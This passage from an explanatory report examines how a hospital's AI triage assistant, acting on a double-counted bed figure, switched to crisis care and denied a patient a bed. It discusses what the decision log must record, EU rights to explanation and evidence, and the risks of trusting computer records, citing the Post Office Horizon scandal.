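| Rule version | Run the program that made the estimate |
| Original estimate | Confirm that the replay reproduces the original result |
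| Threshold | Say whether 0.31 was low enough to rule out crisis care |
| Patients' ratings, in the entry for the bed | Show that the wrong regime changed who got the bed |
| Link from the bed's entry to entry 42 | Connect this allocation to this switch |
| Authority | Identify who approved the rules or could have stopped the switch |
| Display | Establish what the doctor could have noticed |
| Entry number and hash | Detect a missing or altered entry |

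The other fields matter less here. The previous regime is also in entry 41, and the reviewer can calculate the cost of the rejected alternative. The expiry time would matter only if the assistant had allocated the bed after 04:14.

Two of these gaps have caused trouble in a working system. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes software agents that checked the identity of applicants for consumer credit. Because an out-of-date policy had stayed in their document store, the agents kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The agents' tool calls were logged, but nobody could match them to individual decisions. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu are consultants writing about their own deployment, and they credit internal audit with finding both problems.

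### Errors visible at the time and errors visible only afterwards

The hospital or its supplier could have caught the error in patient A's case before the assistant allocated the bed. The correct figure was already in the admissions list at 02:13, and the supplier could have programmed the assistant to compare the two sources. A doctor who saw "Beds 118% full" while walking past empty beds also had reason to object.

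Suppose instead that ambulances had moved 24 patients to another hospital at 02:05, but staff did not enter the transfers until 03:00. The true occupancy at 02:14 would still be 94%, and the replay would still give 0.31. But the feed and the admissions list would both have shown 118% when the assistant switched. Patient A would have lost the bed under the wrong regime in either case, but there is much less reason to blame anyone on duty in the second case. To tell the cases apart, the reviewer needs to know both when each patient left and when staff entered the departure.

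A third possibility is that 118% was correct and the assistant expected more casualties who never arrived. The hospital might owe patient A an explanation, but she could not prove the switch unreasonable by showing that the casualties never came. If the estimates are accurate as probabilities, about 28 in every 100 switches made at an estimate of 0.72 will turn out to have been unnecessary, so a fair replay uses only the information available at 02:14.

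### Who can see the record in the EU

Patient A might have three legal routes to the record, but they start on different dates, and not all of them will have started by 9 February 2027, the date of the decision.

The first is Article 86 of the AI Act, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces as amended in July 2026. It gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Patient A could therefore ask the hospital for an explanation even if a doctor had made the final decision. But the right would not apply if the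 assistant were high-risk only as a medical device under Annex I.

The active regime looks like a main element of the decision, because the other regime would have given her the bed. She has a weaker claim to see the evidence that triggered it. The hospital might reply that crisis care applied because beds were short, without giving the figure of 118%. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that Article 86 must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. An explanation without the figure would not enable her to do that. But Article 86 doesn't mention access to logs or require anyone to reconsider the decision.

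The right's starting date is also open to argument. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it was originally 2 August 2026. The Omnibus has since postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so patient A could argue that the delay does not affect it. The hospital could reply that its assistant was not yet subject to the high-risk rules.

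Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The assessment company told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, but the information it supplied, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

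The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". If the real assessment differed from the one the company had described to her, the company had to explain the difference. Patient A could use this reasoning if the hospital's log recorded one regime and the assistant's decisions followed another.

The company could not satisfy the duty by sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. That would not help patient A much, because she could learn that a higher survival benefit would have got her the bed without learning that the assistant had the wrong bed count. She could argue for a fuller explanation, because the Court said that the "logic"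 can also concern the use of non-personal data. On that reading, the weights are principles that the assistant applied to her, and the bed count is part of the procedure that selected them. The Court did not consider a system with two sets of priorities, so another court could reject this interpretation.

The GDPR right is seriously limited because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about credit scoring, the same court treated a score as such a decision when a lender relied heavily on it. Patient A could argue that a doctor who accepted every recommendation within seconds relied on the assistant in the same way. If the doctor really considered both patients, Article 15(1)(h) would probably not cover the decision. The GDPR also restricts solely automated decisions based on health data, which gives hospitals a legal reason to involve a doctor.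 If patient A had died, her family could not rely on the GDPR, because it does not protect dead people's data, but national law might help them.

The third route is a claim for compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for death, injury and certain other damage caused by defective products. Patient A's heirs could bring the claim if she had died. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December that year, so it would probably not cover the assistant if the hospital had been using it since 2025.

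A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. This would help a family who received a year's worth of minute-by-minute entries in machine-readable codes.

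If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the claimant proves an obvious malfunction, or a breach of mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

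The family would still face three problems. The defendant is normally the manufacturer, so the supplier could say that the hospital holds the log. A double-counted ward also looks like a fault in the hospital's bed system rather than in the assistant. The family could answer that the Directive takes account of how connected products can foreseeably affect one another, and that a safe triage assistant would check an occupancy figure above 100% before acting on it. Finally, they would need to link the defect to her death. Getting the bed would have improved her chances, but with a survival benefit of 0.4 it might not have saved her.

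| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The hospital | The data controller, probably the hospital | The defendant, normally the supplier |
| Main condition | Decision based on an Annex III system | Solely automated decision | Plausible claim for death, injury or other listed damage |
| Available for a decision on 9 February 2027 | Open to argument | Yes | Only if the assistant was new to the market or newly in service after 8 December 2026 |
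| Active regime | Probably | Probably | Yes, if relevant and at the defendant's disposal |
| Triggering evidence | Arguable | Arguable | Yes, on the same conditions |

None of the three mentions value regimes. A court can order a supplier to hand over a bed count only if somebody stored it. If nobody did, the family would have to rely on the presumptions about defects. The family would have up to three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who was liable, but the AI Act's general minimum for keeping logs is six months.

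### Do explanations and appeals help?

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested how people judge an automated decision under different safeguards. The researchers showed 267 online participants a story in which a bank rejects Kim's loan application. The story varied in whether it included an explanation and whether it included a human overseer. Kim had either no right of appeal, a right to object and add information, or a right to a completely new decision by another person. The loan was for a house in some versions and a holiday in others.

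Explanations made participants rate the information Kim received as fairer. The effect was large (partial eta squared of 0.22): explanations accounted for about 22% of the variation left after removing the effects of the other factors. A right of appeal made the procedure seem fairer (partial eta squared of 0.14), and the two kinds of appeal did about equally well. The researchers found no evidence that a human overseer made the procedure seem fairer, and a further analysis moderately favoured there being no effect.

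Participants' ratings of Kim's chance to express her views were higher with an appeal but still negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, they were −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with a chance to object and −0.65 with a new decision-maker. Ratings of her influence over the outcome also stayed below zero. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

The participants judged a fictional person's treatment in a study that typically took under eight minutes. None of them had to find an error or write an appeal, so the study didn't test whether explanations help people win appeals. A hospital might make its triage procedure seem fairer by adding a complaints form, even if its records left out the bed count and no complaint could succeed. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examined how the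 choice of decision-makers affects perceptions of fairness, which is also a different question from whether a challenge corrects a mistake.

There appears to be no published experiment in which people used a regime record to challenge a decision. A useful experiment would give participants some correct decisions and some made under the wrong regime. Some participants would see only the regime's name, and others would also see the evidence that triggered it. Researchers could then count how many correct and wrong decisions each group challenged.

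### Irreversible harm, secrecy and blame

Patient A cannot get the bed back. Courts are far too slow to help with such decisions. In the Austrian case, a court found in the customer's favour in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not explain what the company owed her until February 2025. This is a strong argument for a display, and for letting a senior doctor suspend crisis care immediately. But the record can still help other patients. Once the hospital knows entry 42 was wrong, it can find every allocation that refers to it and contact the people affected, including those who never complained.

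Suppliers may argue that the record contains trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was involved. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as patient B's ratings. Information counts as a trade secret only if it has commercial value because it is secret. This is plausible for the estimator's code but not for the hospital's bed count. The family might still have to accept a ruling based on evidence they could not examine.

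A record can also shift blame onto the person nearest the screen. Entry 42 shows that the doctor's display read "Beds 118% full" from 02:14:08. A hospital could cite this to argue that the doctor should have noticed the mistake, although the doctor may have been treating someone then. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can make a problem appear to be in the wrong place. A fuller record would include who renamed the ward, whether the feed had failed before, and whether the doctor had the time and authority to intervene. The European Union's Directive gives the supplier less to gain from blaming the doctor, because a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

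### When the defendant wrote the log

The hospital and supplier write the log that the family needs to use against them, and they may also be the first to investigate it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. A copy of the log's hashes held outside both organisations would show whether the log had since been altered, but not whether the recorded bed count was correct.

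The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm can follow when courts trust computer records too readily. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, sometimes showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found that software errors had caused such shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, criticising the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

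A legal presumption made these cases harder to defend. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after which courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster who suspected an error therefore had to find evidence of it, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases, though this did not itself change the law.

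Patient A's family would be bringing a claim rather than defending a prosecution, but if the court presumed the bed feed correct, they would similarly have to disprove the 118% figure using data that only the hospital and its supplier held. Under the Product Liability Directive, by contrast, a defendant that withholds relevant evidence risks having its product presumed defective.
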